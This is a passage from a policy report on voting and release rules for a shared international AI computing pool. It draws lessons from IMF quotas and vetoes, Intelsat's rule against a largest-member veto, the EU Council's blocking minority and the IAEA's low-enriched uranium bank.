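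ITER's founding agreement requires members to license inventions they make in the project to one another, royalty-free, for publicly funded fusion research. A member such as South Korea therefore doesn't have to win a Council vote each time it wants to use another member's invention for that purpose.

This model's weak point is that its budget must be unanimous. A member with 9.1% of the votes can threaten everyone's access by refusing to approve the money that keeps the shared machine running. An AI pool that copied the model could prevent this by letting the previous year's budget continue until members agree on a new one. Each member could still veto increases, which would protect it from paying more than it had promised.

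### Whether a dominant state would accept the split

The 1994 seabed agreement comes closest to this division of powers. The American executive accepted it, but the Senate has not approved it in 32 years, so the case is evidence that a dominant state can accept such a division in negotiations, but not that it will ratify one. The United States also had less to give up than it would in AI, because the seabed authority was to govern minerals that nobody was yet mining commercially.

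ITER operates as an organisation, but the United States is one of six equal minority contributors there. Europe, the largest contributor, hosts the reactor and kept a veto over the most important decisions. It let the other six have the same veto, but that is little evidence of whether it would have given up its own.

In 1946 the United States offered to give up a veto while it was the only country with atomic bombs. But it could expect most other governments to vote with it, and under Baruch's timetable it would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Later, in Intelsat, it accepted a rule meant to keep it from blocking decisions alone.

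A dominant state might therefore accept the split if it kept control of its own obligations and expected the other members to share its main interests. The United States has a much better alternative to joining in AI than it had in seabed mining, because most of the world's AI computing power is already there. Its partners would have to offer something it could not easily obtain alone, such as large supplies of electricity or chipmaking equipment, and they would have more leverage before handing it over than afterwards.

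## Weighted votes and high thresholds at the IMF

The IMF requires different majorities for lending money and for raising it. A loan needs more than half of the votes cast, while any change in members' subscriptions needs 85% of all votes. The United States has 16.49% of all votes, so it can block an increase in subscriptions alone, but not a loan to another member.

### How members get their votes

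Each member has a quota, the sum it must subscribe to the fund. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its unit of account, whose value depends on a basket of major currencies. According to the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026), quotas also guide how much a member can borrow and, together with "basic votes", determine its voting power.

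Under Article XII of the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, each member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus an equal share of the basic votes. Basic votes make up 5.502% of all votes, or 1,452 for each of the 191 members. The IMF fixed that percentage in its 2008 reform package so that basic votes would no longer lose weight as quotas grew.

Ethiopia has 4,459 votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). Its quota of SDR 300.7 million provides 3,007 of them, and the rest are basic votes. Ethiopia thus has 0.06% of the quotas but 0.09% of the votes. The United States has a quota of about SDR 83 billion, which is 17.4% of the total, and 16.49% of the votes. Basic votes reduce the US share by less than one percentage point, too little to remove its veto.

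The Executive Board, which approves loans, has 25 directors. Some represent a single country, while others represent a group of countries and must cast all the group's votes the same way.

### Which decisions need which majority

The Articles, reprinted in Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act*, require a majority of the votes cast unless they specify otherwise. Some decisions require 70% or 85% of the total voting power, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The table draws on a list of these special majorities in *IMF Financial Operations* (2016).

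| Decision | Majority needed | Article | Can the US block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a loan or release its next instalment | over half of votes cast | XII, s. 5(c) | no |
| Declare a member ineligible to borrow | over half of votes cast | V, s. 5; XII, s. 5(c) | no |
| Set the interest rate on loans | 70% | V, s. 8(d) | no |
| Let a borrower repay after the maximum period | 70% | V, s. 7(g) | no |
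| Suspend a member's voting rights | 70% | XXVI, s. 2(b) | no |
| Change quotas | 85% | III, s. 2(c) | yes |
| Create new SDRs | 85% | XVIII, s. 4 | yes |
| Sell gold | 85% | V, s. 12 | yes |
| Expel a member | a majority of governors, holding 85% | XXVI, s. 2(c) | yes |
| Amend the Articles | three-fifths of members, holding 85% | XXVIII(a) | yes |

The last column follows from the blocking test. The other members hold 83.51% of the votes, which is well above 70% but 1.49 points short of 85%. Japan, China and Germany have a combined share of about 17.5%, so they could also block an 85% decision if they acted together.

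The original Articles, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required four-fifths of the votes to change quotas. Under that rule, the United States could not block a change today. Later amendments raised the threshold to 85%. Lowering it would take another amendment, which the United States could block.

American governments have watched this margin closely. When the U.S. Treasury (2013) asked Congress to approve an earlier reform, it wrote that the United States would "continue to preserve its veto power and leadership position".

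### Approving and stopping a loan

The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) confirms that individual loan programmes need only 50% of the votes. The United States therefore has no formal veto over another member's loan. If every director votes, it needs allies with about a third of all votes to defeat a loan. Even with Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, it would have only about 36%.

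Even if some directors were absent, the others could still approve the loan without the United States. The rule counts only votes cast, but the Board can meet only if the directors present hold at least half of the total voting power. In the smallest such meeting, the United States would have 16.49 of the 50 percentage points present, and the others would have a majority with 33.51.

A simple majority can also stop a member from borrowing. Under Article V, the IMF may limit borrowing by a member that uses the money contrary to the fund's purposes, and may declare the member ineligible if it does not reply satisfactorily. For these votes, Article XII adds votes to members whose currency the IMF has lent out and takes votes from those that have borrowed, up to a quarter of their quota-based votes. This favours creditors, but the United States still has far too few votes to veto a decision to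 stop lending to an ally, though it could block the ally's expulsion.

Most IMF loans also need Board approval more than once. The IMF pays them in instalments after checking that the borrower has met agreed conditions, and the Board has to complete each review. Guinea-Bissau reached its eighth review in June 2025. No money goes out until the Board acts, so opponents can object again at each review. Some drawings and credit lines are exceptions, covered in *Release on fixed criteria*.

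### American objections in 2025

The IMF can approve loans without the support of its largest shareholder, the United States. For April to June 2025, the U.S. Treasury's *Quarterly Report to Congress on International Monetary Fund Lending* lists 11 decisions. The United States supported two, abstained on five and opposed four, on Mali, Pakistan, the Central African Republic and The Gambia. The Board approved all 11. For October to December, the Treasury lists 13 decisions, of which the United States supported six and abstained on seven. The Board approved all of those too.

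Twelve of the 16 decisions that the United States did not support involved the Resilience and Sustainability Facility, which lends for reforms related to climate change and pandemics. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named this financing in a statement as an example of lower-value work. On 8 December 2025, the American director approved a $1 billion instalment of Pakistan's main loan and abstained on another $200 million from the facility.

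The Democratic Republic of the Congo kept its access after American policy changed. In January 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury, the United States supported the country's request to borrow from the facility. In December the United States abstained on the first review, and the Board still released the money. If each instalment had needed 85% of the total voting power, the American abstention alone would have blocked the payment.

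These lists include only loans that the Board approved, so they don't show how many requests American opposition kept from reaching a vote. An American vote against a loan is also not always a serious attempt to stop it. The U.S. Code requires the Treasury to oppose certain loans if it judges that the borrower is unlikely to repay in full, even when the American vote has no chance of deciding the outcome.

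### Influence before the vote

The IMF's Executive Board seldom takes a formal vote. Under its rules, the chair must work out the "sense of the meeting", a position backed by directors with enough votes to pass it. Any director can ask for a formal vote. One director's objection therefore doesn't block a loan, but directors usually look for wording that nearly everyone can accept.

A large member has more room to influence a decision before the Board meets. The Board works largely from papers by IMF management and staff, according to the IMF's description of the Board's role. A government that can persuade management and staff to delay a request or attach harder conditions doesn't need to defeat it later.

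During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States delayed British borrowing from the IMF by refusing to support it while British troops remained in Egypt. Britain announced in early December that it would withdraw, and within days the Board approved about $1.3 billion. The United States did not have half of the votes then either, but it could delay the loan because Britain was unwilling to bring a request to the Board against American opposition.

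Statistical studies find political influence over a much larger number of loans. Strom Thacker's *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999) compares the IMF loans of 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994 with their votes on United Nations resolutions that the American government considered important. Countries that moved closer to the American position were more likely to receive a loan, after allowing for their economic circumstances. Part of this link could have another cause, such as a new government that wanted both market reforms and better relations with Washington.

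*Global Horse Trading* (2009), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, reduces that problem by studying temporary members of the UN Security Council, whose votes are more valuable to the major powers during their two-year terms. In data from 1951 to 2004, temporary members were more likely to be in an IMF programme, and their programmes tended to carry fewer conditions. Much of the rotation on the Council has little to do with countries' finances, so this is better evidence of political favour. But it doesn't separate American influence from that of other large shareholders, and it is stronger evidence of help for useful countries than of cutting off unfriendly ones.

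Other members use informal pressure too. In autumn 2024 the IMF indefinitely postponed its first planned official visit to Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The visit was for routine economic monitoring rather than a loan. The Congressional Research Service notes that several European countries reportedly objected to it.

The evidence suggests that the simple-majority rule limits American power over loans but does not remove it. The United States can delay a request or make it harder, and a borrower that needs American goodwill may not ask at all. But if management brings a loan forward and most other members want it, the United States can be outvoted, as it was four times in one quarter of 2025.

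### The stalled quota increase

The formal veto applies to the size of the fund. On 15 December 2023 the IMF's Board of Governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which would raise the total from SDR 476.4 billion to about SDR 715 billion. Because the increase is proportional, the United States would keep its share. The governors paired the increase with a cut in the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a supplementary credit line from 40 participants.

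The vote needed 85%, so it could not have passed without the United States. Even after approval, Article III bars any change to a member's quota without that member's consent. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), the governors also required that no increase take effect until members with at least 85% of total quotas have consented and participants with at least 90% of NAB credit have agreed to the cut in that credit.

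According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025), 109 members with 70.22% of quotas had consented by 30 April 2025. Six months later, 132 members with 72.78% had consented. The United States had not, and it was also one of the two NAB participants that had yet to consent. All other members together hold only about 82.6% of quotas, so the consent condition gives the United States a second veto, based on its share of quotas rather than votes.

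The IMF's Executive Board has repeatedly extended the deadline for members to consent to the quota increases, six months at a time. It approved extensions on 8 November 2024 and in May and November 2025. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records another, approved on 8 May 2026, which runs until 15 November 2026. An extension needs only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States cannot make the proposal lapse by refusing more time. The other members can keep extending the deadline indefinitely, but they cannot put the increases into effect without the United States.

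The obstacle is the US Congress, which has to authorise the American increase. The Biden and Trump administrations both asked it to, but Lawder and Shalal (2026) report for Reuters that the spending law passed in early March 2026 left the increase out. They also report that some Republicans think the deal favours China, because it promises a later revision of quotas that would give large emerging economies more weight. The Trump administration put the request back into its fiscal 2027 budget.

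In June, Representative French Hill of Arkansas tried another route, the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have authorised American consent to an increase of SDR 41.5 billion, subject to a separate appropriation. The House later considered three other Hill amendments on unrelated subjects, listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, expected it to have difficulty in the Senate.

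On 14 October 2026, a month before the latest deadline, Bessent said the administration was still working to secure congressional approval. The increase can't take effect until the United States consents, however often the Board extends the deadline. Congress did not approve the previous quota deal, agreed in 2010, until December 2015.

The delay has done limited damage to lending so far. The American part would mostly move money from the NAB into the quota, so it would add little to what the United States already makes available. The IMF has also kept most of its temporary loans from individual members. By October 2025, creditors with 86% of those commitments had extended them, and the missing extensions had reduced lending capacity by only about 2%. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, told reporters in April 2026 that the fund was not running out of money but wanted a larger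 reserve before the next crisis.

### Replenishing a pool of computing power

The members of an AI pool could copy the IMF's combination of thresholds without noticing how much more power it would give the largest member. Suppose the nine-member pool requires 51 votes to allot computing time and 67 to buy new chips. Member A, with 40 votes, can't stop the 3-vote member from getting computing time, but it can block every chip purchase and leave all nine members with hardware that becomes more outdated each year.

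The IMF can still lend the money its members subscribed ten years ago, which has lost value only through inflation, whereas ten-year-old AI chips have little use at the frontier. The IMF's quota increase has been pending for about three years. If a compute pool bought a leading cluster in 2025 and then waited that long to upgrade, its equipment would have cost a seventh as much as the leading cluster of 2028, based on cost projections by Abecassis and colleagues. The gap in computing power would be even wider, since newer chips do more for the same price.

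Access to models has the same weakness. Members might vote by simple majority to release the pool's current model while A blocks the funds to train its successor. Everyone would still have access to the current model, but it would become outdated.

The pool could avoid this by keeping the IMF's rule that no member pays more without its consent, while dropping the condition that 85% must agree before anyone's increase takes effect. Members that wanted more chips could then buy them without waiting for A. The difficulty is that votes usually follow contributions. If the other eight members raised their contributions by half, they would have 90 votes to A's 40, and A's share would fall to 31%, too little to block a two-thirds majority.

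The United States faces the same risk at the IMF. If the 132 members that had consented by October 2025 had raised their quotas while the United States and the other members kept theirs unchanged, the US voting share would have dropped to about 12%, below the 15% it must exceed to keep its veto. A dominant member of an AI pool would probably foresee this and ask for a veto over purchases. The other members could instead offer it the right to match any increase. It could then pay to keep its share but could not delay the others' purchases.

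The pool would also need to set a deadline for members to pay. The American government voted for the quota increase in 2023, but Congress has still not granted the authority it has been requesting since then. An AI pool that depends on yearly approvals from national legislatures could stall even when every member government wants to buy. Members could reduce that risk by having their legislatures authorise several years of contributions when they ratify the founding agreement.

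## Intelsat's rule against a veto by its largest member

Intelsat's first voting rule was temporary, unlike the IMF's thresholds. The 1964 agreement required members to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973 and ended the American veto. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat as its preferred model for jointly building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

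### The interim rule of 1964

The United States took part through the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company set up under an act of Congress. Comsat also managed the satellites. Each member's votes equaled its quota, which was its percentage share of the cost. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61 votes for Comsat, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, and smaller numbers for 15 others.

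Article V gave the largest member a veto without naming the United States. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and charges, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. Comsat, the US member, held 61 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other 18 members held only 39 votes and could pass none of them without Comsat, while Comsat needed 12.5 votes from the others.

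Under this formula, a member with *w* of the 100 votes has a veto if 100 − *w* is less than *w* + 12.5, so it needs more than 43.75 votes. New members reduced everyone's quota, but the agreement limited their combined share to 17%, so Comsat would keep at least 50.6%. In the nine-member pool, A would not have a veto under the same formula, because it has only 40 votes.

For some decisions, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 if the members had not agreed within 60 days. These decisions covered the choice of satellites for basic global coverage, and the budget items, contracts and launches needed for the system's first phases. Australia, Canada and Japan, the only founding members outside Europe besides the United States, had exactly 8.5 votes between them. The Europeans together could therefore block such a decision for only 60 days. Forethought describes this as the purpose of the lower margin.

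Everything not on the list needed only a majority of the votes cast. That included allotting satellite capacity, so Comsat could decide allotments alone. However, the agreement required the governing committee to meet members' requests as far as feasible. The other members could not hold a meeting without Comsat, because a quorum required the votes present to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 8.5.

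### Votes and the 40% cap

The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), set each member's investment share equal to its share of all members' use of the system. Members that used it little or not at all had a small minimum share. A member's votes on the new Board of Governors were based on the part of its share that came from international services and a few kinds of domestic link, such as those across the high seas. Members therefore could not gain votes by moving ordinary domestic calls onto the satellites.

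Tying votes to use kept each member's votes in line with what it had at stake. But under the same rule in an AI pool, a member that lost its computing time would also lose votes at the next adjustment.

Article IX capped the votes of any one governor at 40% of the total on the Board and divided the excess equally among the other governors. Suppose a governor on a board of 20 is entitled to 52%. It loses 12 percentage points and the other 19 gain about 0.63 each, which more than doubles the votes of a governor that had 0.5%. If the excess were cancelled instead of redistributed, the capped governor would have 40 of the remaining 88 votes, or about 45%.

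The cap alone did not remove the veto. Under the blocking test, a cap removes a veto only if it is no larger than the total vote minus the threshold. The Board's threshold was two-thirds, so the cap would have had to be one-third or lower. With one governor at 40%, the others had only 60%, which was less than the required two-thirds.

### A second way to pass a decision

Governors had to seek unanimity first. If they failed, a decision of substance passed in either of two ways:

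- at least four governors with at least two-thirds of the votes supported it, or
- all the governors but three supported it, however few votes they had.

A double majority makes a proposal meet two conditions at once, whereas this rule let it pass by meeting either one.

Suppose a board has 20 governors, and the one with 40% of the votes opposes a proposal that the other 19 support. Those 19 cannot pass it by the first route, because they have only 60% of the votes, but they can pass it by the second, which needs 17 governors. The proposal still passes if two governors join the largest one in opposing it, but fails if three do, because only 16 remain in favour.

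To block a decision, opponents must defeat both routes, which normally takes at least four governors who together hold more than a third of the votes. The four governors are needed to defeat the second route, and the share of the votes to defeat the first. Opponents could also defeat the first route by leaving fewer than four governors in favour, but this is unlikely because it would take 17 opponents on a board of 20.

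The largest member thus lost its veto, but it needed only three allies to block a decision, and those allies could have very small investments. Besides about 20 governors for the larger investors, the Board could have up to five governors for regional groups of at least five members each, regardless of how much those members had invested. A government with 40% of the votes and enough diplomatic influence over three such groups could still have stopped a decision.

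The quorum rule had the same two routes. A meeting needed either a majority of the governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors. If the largest member of the 20-member board walked out, the remaining 19 could carry on and vote. The largest member also could not easily keep the Board from meeting, since *Article IX*, in the copy from the Japanese space agency JAXA, requires at least four meetings a year.

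Governors settled procedural questions by simple majority, with one vote each. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural, and two-thirds of the governors present and voting, again with one vote each, could overrule that decision. The largest member therefore could not use its voting weight to change whether a question was treated as procedural.

The Board also only recommended the general rules for allotting satellite capacity. The Meeting of Signatories, where every member had one vote, could adopt them with the support of two-thirds of those voting. The Meeting also decided whether to raise the ceiling on members' capital contributions, so the largest member lacked the veto over increases that it has at the IMF.

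### The rule in the nine-member pool

Under Intelsat's rule, the nine-member pool could pass a proposal with either a two-thirds majority of votes or the support of any six members. A would then need three allies to block a proposal, and the members with 3, 5 and 6 votes would be enough. Four or more of the other eight members could block one without A if they had at least 34 votes together. Of the 70 possible groups of four, 15 have that many.

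By Coleman's measure, A's power to prevent action would fall from 100% to 62%. Its power to initiate action would fall much less, from 45% to 38%. The pool could act more easily, since 38% of all combinations of votes would pass a proposal, up from 31%.

But six members are only two-thirds of the pool, and the six smallest, with 38 votes, could overrule the three largest, which have 62. They could release computing time that A wanted to withhold, or cut off a member that A wanted to protect. Large contributors would have good reason to reject a rule that gave a group with 38% of the votes that power.

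A pool could allow fewer dissenters, which would make A's position stronger:

| Second route | Members needed | Allies A needs to block | Fewest votes that can outvote A | A's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | – | 100% |
| all but one | 8 | 1 | 60 | 99% |
| all but two | 7 | 2 | 48 | 89% |
| all but three | 6 | 3 | 38 | 62% |

"All but two" looks like a reasonable compromise for nine members. A could not block a decision alone or with one ally, and the members outvoting it would have nearly half the votes. "All but one" also removes A's veto, but A could still block a decision by persuading one other government, perhaps one that depended on it for chips.

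### Why "all but three" depends on the size of the board

Three dissenters were a small part of Intelsat's Board. SpaceNews put the number of governors at 27 shortly before the organisation became a private company, so 24 would have had to agree. On a small board, allowing three dissenters would let a much smaller share of the members decide.

| Governors | All but three | Share of governors |
|---|---|---|
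| 27 | 24 | 89% |
| 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |

The second route requires a majority of the board only when there are seven or more governors. With six, opposing groups of three could each pass what they wanted. With five, two governors would make a quorum and could pass a decision against the other three, and two of those three could then reverse it.

Intelsat's rule for amending its treaty scaled better with the number of members. According to Forethought, an amendment needed either two-thirds of the member states with two-thirds of the investment, or 85% of the member states regardless of investment. On a board of 20, 85% is 17 governors, the same as "all but three". With nine members it rounds up to eight, but with six or fewer it means everyone, which would restore the largest member's veto. A very small pool should therefore add that one dissenter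 can never defeat a vote under the 85% rule.

### The EU Council's four-member minimum

The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote on EU laws, uses a similar safeguard. Most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. Forethought explains this minimum as a way to keep the three largest members from vetoing laws together.

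Any 24 of the EU's 27 member states can always pass a law, just as any 24 governors could always pass a decision on Intelsat's board of 27. The EU gives small states more protection in another respect. A law always needs at least 15 states in favour, so any 13 can block it, however few people they represent. On Intelsat's board, 13 governors could block a decision only if they had more than a third of the votes.

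The EU's combination is safer for a pool whose smaller members worry about being outvoted by a few large ones. It is also slower, because a handful of large contributors cannot decide quickly on their own. The EU's "four", like Intelsat's "three", is a fixed number chosen for a large membership.

### Why the United States accepted the change

The other members could not force the United States to give up its veto. The new agreement could take effect only after two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the quotas, had accepted it, and the United States held more than half of the quotas. Until then, the 1964 agreement stayed in force.

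The first American proposal would have preserved the veto. According to the U.S. government's *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, the United States suggested in October 1967 a 50% cap on any member's share of the vote and a two-thirds majority for all decisions of substance. If the United States held the full 50%, the other members would have only half of the votes, too few to pass such a decision without it. The American position paper for the February 1969 conference kept the 50% cap.

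In October 1968, European members asked that neither one country nor the two or three largest together be able to "prevent or impose a decision" by weight of votes. The final text met this demand by requiring at least four governors to pass or block a decision.

By November 1968, American officials had privately concluded that they could not keep the veto. A State Department paper in the U.S. government's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* called it "not obtainable" because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. The paper compared two replacements, cutting the American vote or forbidding a veto by one, two or three members. The officials much preferred the second, which would leave the United States with all its votes for passing proposals. They also thought the United States would lose little from a ban on vetoes by any two members, because it could almost always find two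 or more others unwilling to overrule it on an important matter.

The paper advised trading the veto for something of value, such as a promise that Comsat would remain manager. The United States ended up with both a vote cap and the ban on small-group vetoes, but Comsat did get a six-year contract to keep managing most of the system.

The veto was also likely to expire. State Department officials expected the American share to stay above one-third, enough to block decisions under a two-thirds rule, for at least three to five years. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who chaired the American delegation in the final stage, recalled that Comsat expected other countries' use to grow faster than its own and accepted that an organisation with so many new members had to change. After 27 months of talks, 73 of the 79 members approved the agreements in May 1971, with none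 opposed and four abstaining, according to The American Presidency Project.

Neither account establishes which reason mattered most. The State Department paper was written two and a half years before the final agreement, under a different president, and Washburn was defending a deal he had negotiated himself. But in both accounts, the American share was going to fall. This makes Intelsat a weaker precedent for AI, because a state that expects to become more dominant has less reason to trade away a veto. *AI climate trajectories* projects that the American share of data-centre capacity will rise between 2024 and 2030.

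### How often governors used the rule

Forethought, citing the political scientist George Codding, reports that members took most decisions without a vote under the interim arrangements. It is unclear how often governors voted on the Board after 1973, or whether they ever used the "all but three" route to overrule the United States. The rule may have shaped their bargaining even if they rarely used it, as Leech argues of voting strength in general. But frequent agreement could equally mean that governors avoided proposals the United States disliked.

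The Board acted against American wishes at least once. SpaceNews reported that while Congress was considering legislation on Intelsat's privatisation, the Board took steps to convene an emergency meeting of the 143 members and an arbitration tribunal. The United States might have faced expulsion if the tribunal had found that the law broke American obligations and the US government had done nothing about it. This shows that the largest investor could not count on the Board to stay passive, but it does not show that the second route was necessary. If the American share had by then fallen below a third, the other governors could have reached two-thirds of the votes without the United States.

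There is also little evidence on whether the rule protected anyone from a political cut-off. INTELSAT (1993) describes a plan for cut-offs over unpaid bills. Intelsat's managers proposed to refuse additional service to users who were 30 days late and to make all of those users' service subject to suspension after 150 days. Managers could make exceptions but would have to report them to the Board of Governors, so a customer could lose its satellite link without a Board vote.

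## Release on fixed criteria

Intelsat's proposed cut-off for unpaid bills depended on a condition that its managers could check in their own accounts. An organisation can also use checkable conditions to start supply. It agrees on release criteria in advance, and any member that meets them receives the shared good without a new political vote that another state could block.

Someone still has to decide whether a member meets the criteria, and a hostile state can try to influence that decision. Its chances of success depend on how much judgement each criterion requires.

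### How much discretion a criterion leaves

| What settles the criterion | Example | What a hostile member can do |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable fact | The member has paid this quarter's contribution | Try to change the rule |
| An official's finding | The director finds that the member's data centre is secure | Persuade or put pressure on the director |
| A board's approval of that finding | The board votes to confirm what the director found | Gather enough votes to block approval |

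If a board has to approve the finding that an applicant meets the criteria, release becomes an ordinary supply decision again. In the nine-member pool, member A could block approval at a threshold of 67 however clearly the applicant qualified. If an official decides, A has to persuade that official, though the official may need A's support for a budget or a second term. If release depends on a measurable fact, A has nothing to argue about, but few questions about security or misuse can be settled by measurement.

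An applicant normally has to meet every criterion. Its access is therefore only as secure as the criterion that opponents can contest most easily.

### The IAEA Board and its votes

The IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which manufacturers make into fuel for most power reactors. The IAEA describes the bank as a last resort.

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which set the release criteria, has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 states as the most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide or in their region. The yearly conference of all member states elects the other 22 for two years. The most advanced states, which include the main sellers of enriched uranium, therefore keep their seats year after year. Developing countries objected to this when governments negotiated the IAEA's founding statute. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, quotes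 an Indian delegate who warned in 1956 that domination of the Board by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation".

Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, each governor has one vote and 24 governors make a quorum. Most decisions need a majority of those voting yes or no, so abstentions do not count, and a tied proposal fails. The budget, the appointment of the Director General and a few procedural questions need a two-thirds majority. No state has a veto, and if all 35 governors vote on an ordinary question, 18 can pass it.

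In practice the Board usually seeks consensus, which gave objectors more power than the voting rule did. In June 2009 it considered the fuel bank and a Russian offer to keep a reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia for the IAEA to release, but approved neither. Opponents feared that assured supply would weaken their right under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to develop their own nuclear technology.

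Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that Russia asked for a vote that November and won it by 23 to 8, with three abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa were among those voting against. If the Board had required consensus, any one of the eight opponents could have blocked the reserve.

The Board approved the IAEA's own bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six countries abstaining and Pakistan absent. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* gives several reasons for the wider support: the United States had lobbied heavily, some strong opponents had left the Board, and the plan now stated that a country could use the bank without giving up its right to enrich uranium.

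### Moving the decision from the Board to an official

The IAEA's statute was an obstacle to automatic release because it requires the Board to consider each request for help with a nuclear project. Johan Rautenbach, the agency's legal adviser, suggested a way around this at a conference in 2006. In *Roles of the Agency*, he explained that the Board could treat the whole supply scheme as a single project, set the same criteria for every state and let the Director General apply them. He expected this to keep out the political considerations that had caused the cut-off.

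In a chapter of *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011), Anton Khlopkov warns that the governments that stopped a country's commercial supply for political reasons may also sit on the Board, where they could try to block the replacement supply.

The Board accepted this argument for Angarsk. Under its 2009 resolution, the Director General does not need "case-by-case" authorisation to conclude a supply agreement with an eligible state, but should keep the Board informed. The IAEA describes the same arrangement for its own bank. The Director General decides whether a request meets the Board's criteria and keeps the Board informed, and the procedure includes no further Board vote.

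The IAEA's statute forbids the Director General to take instructions from any government, but it also places the office under the Board's authority and control. A single hostile state therefore cannot order the Director General to refuse a request, but a majority of the Board probably could, and the Board would hear about the request before any uranium left Kazakhstan.

### The five criteria

A state has to meet five criteria to buy from the bank.

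| Criterion | What settles it | What an opponent could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to a power plant | The Director General's judgement | Whether the circumstances are exceptional |
| The state cannot get uranium on the market, from another state or by other means | The Director General's judgement | Whether it has tried every seller |
| The IAEA's latest yearly report on inspections concludes that the state has diverted no declared nuclear material | A conclusion that IAEA staff have already reached | Little, once the report is out |
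| The Board is not considering any issue about safeguards in that state | The Board's business at the time | Whether there is an issue, which an opponent can raise itself |
| The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force | A fact | Nothing |

Safeguards are the inspections and record checks the IAEA uses to verify that a state is not turning nuclear material into weapons. A comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, not only the uranium it buys from the bank.

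The criterion about the Board's business may be the easiest for a hostile state to exploit, even though it looks like a simple question of fact. Under the Board's rules, any IAEA member can put an item on the provisional agenda, and any Board member can call a meeting. A state that wanted to hold up a rival's request could therefore submit an item about the rival's safeguards record.

A majority of the Board could delete that item when it adopted the agenda. Until then, the Director General would have to decide whether an item one government had just submitted was already an issue "under consideration". If so, one state could, at least temporarily, stop a release without winning a vote. The inspection criterion is much safer for the applicant, because IAEA staff reach that conclusion every year for reasons unrelated to any request for fuel.

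### From request to delivery

Once the Director General accepts a state's request, the state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which houses the uranium, then prepares the cylinders and sends them by train to a facility that can turn the contents into fuel. Kazakhstan and the states along the route must also let the shipment through, under agreements covered in *Stopping supply without a vote*.

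The bank's supply agreement limits what a state may do with the uranium it buys. According to Rauf (2015), the state may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant that lost its supply, and it needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich the uranium further or pass it on. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any country's export controls.

Some supplier states also proposed that the IAEA obtain the original supplier state's consent before each release of uranium. This would have let that state veto a release even when the recipient met the Board's criteria. IAEA staff objected that the bank could not then offer a credible guarantee, and Rauf argued that the agency should buy only from sellers who would give up such rights. The model supply agreement still refers to the IAEA's obligations to the states where the uranium originated, so the guarantee depends partly on the agency's purchase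 terms.

Nobody has tested the procedure. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the Ulba plant, no state has asked for uranium since the bank began operating in late 2019. The IAEA expected requests to be rare because the commercial market normally works, so the lack of requests is not a sign of failure. But it is still unknown whether a Director General would release fuel against the wishes of a powerful member.

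### Can an official judge why supply failed?

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, doubted that the Director General could judge whether a disruption qualified. The 2009 draft limited the bank to disruptions "not related to technical or commercial considerations". In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, he pointed out that the IAEA does not know what private fuel contracts contain and has no competence to rule on who broke one. Such contracts typically leave that to a tribunal of three arbitrators, who may take months or years. He also questioned whether the Director General could confirm that a state had failed to find another seller.

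The objection is serious because suppliers rarely have to admit a political motive. A government that wants to cut off a customer can delay an export licence, and the seller can then blame paperwork or a late payment.

The best available answer to Goldschmidt's objection is in the documents that the Board approved for Angarsk five months later. Khlopkov writes that, in practice, the IAEA would consider a claim of disruption if there was prima facie evidence for it (enough to establish the claim unless someone rebuts it) and no clear information to the contrary. This answers much of the objection because the Director General no longer has to settle the contract dispute. However, a supplier could still submit "clear information" that the customer had not paid, and the Director General would then have to decide whom to believe.

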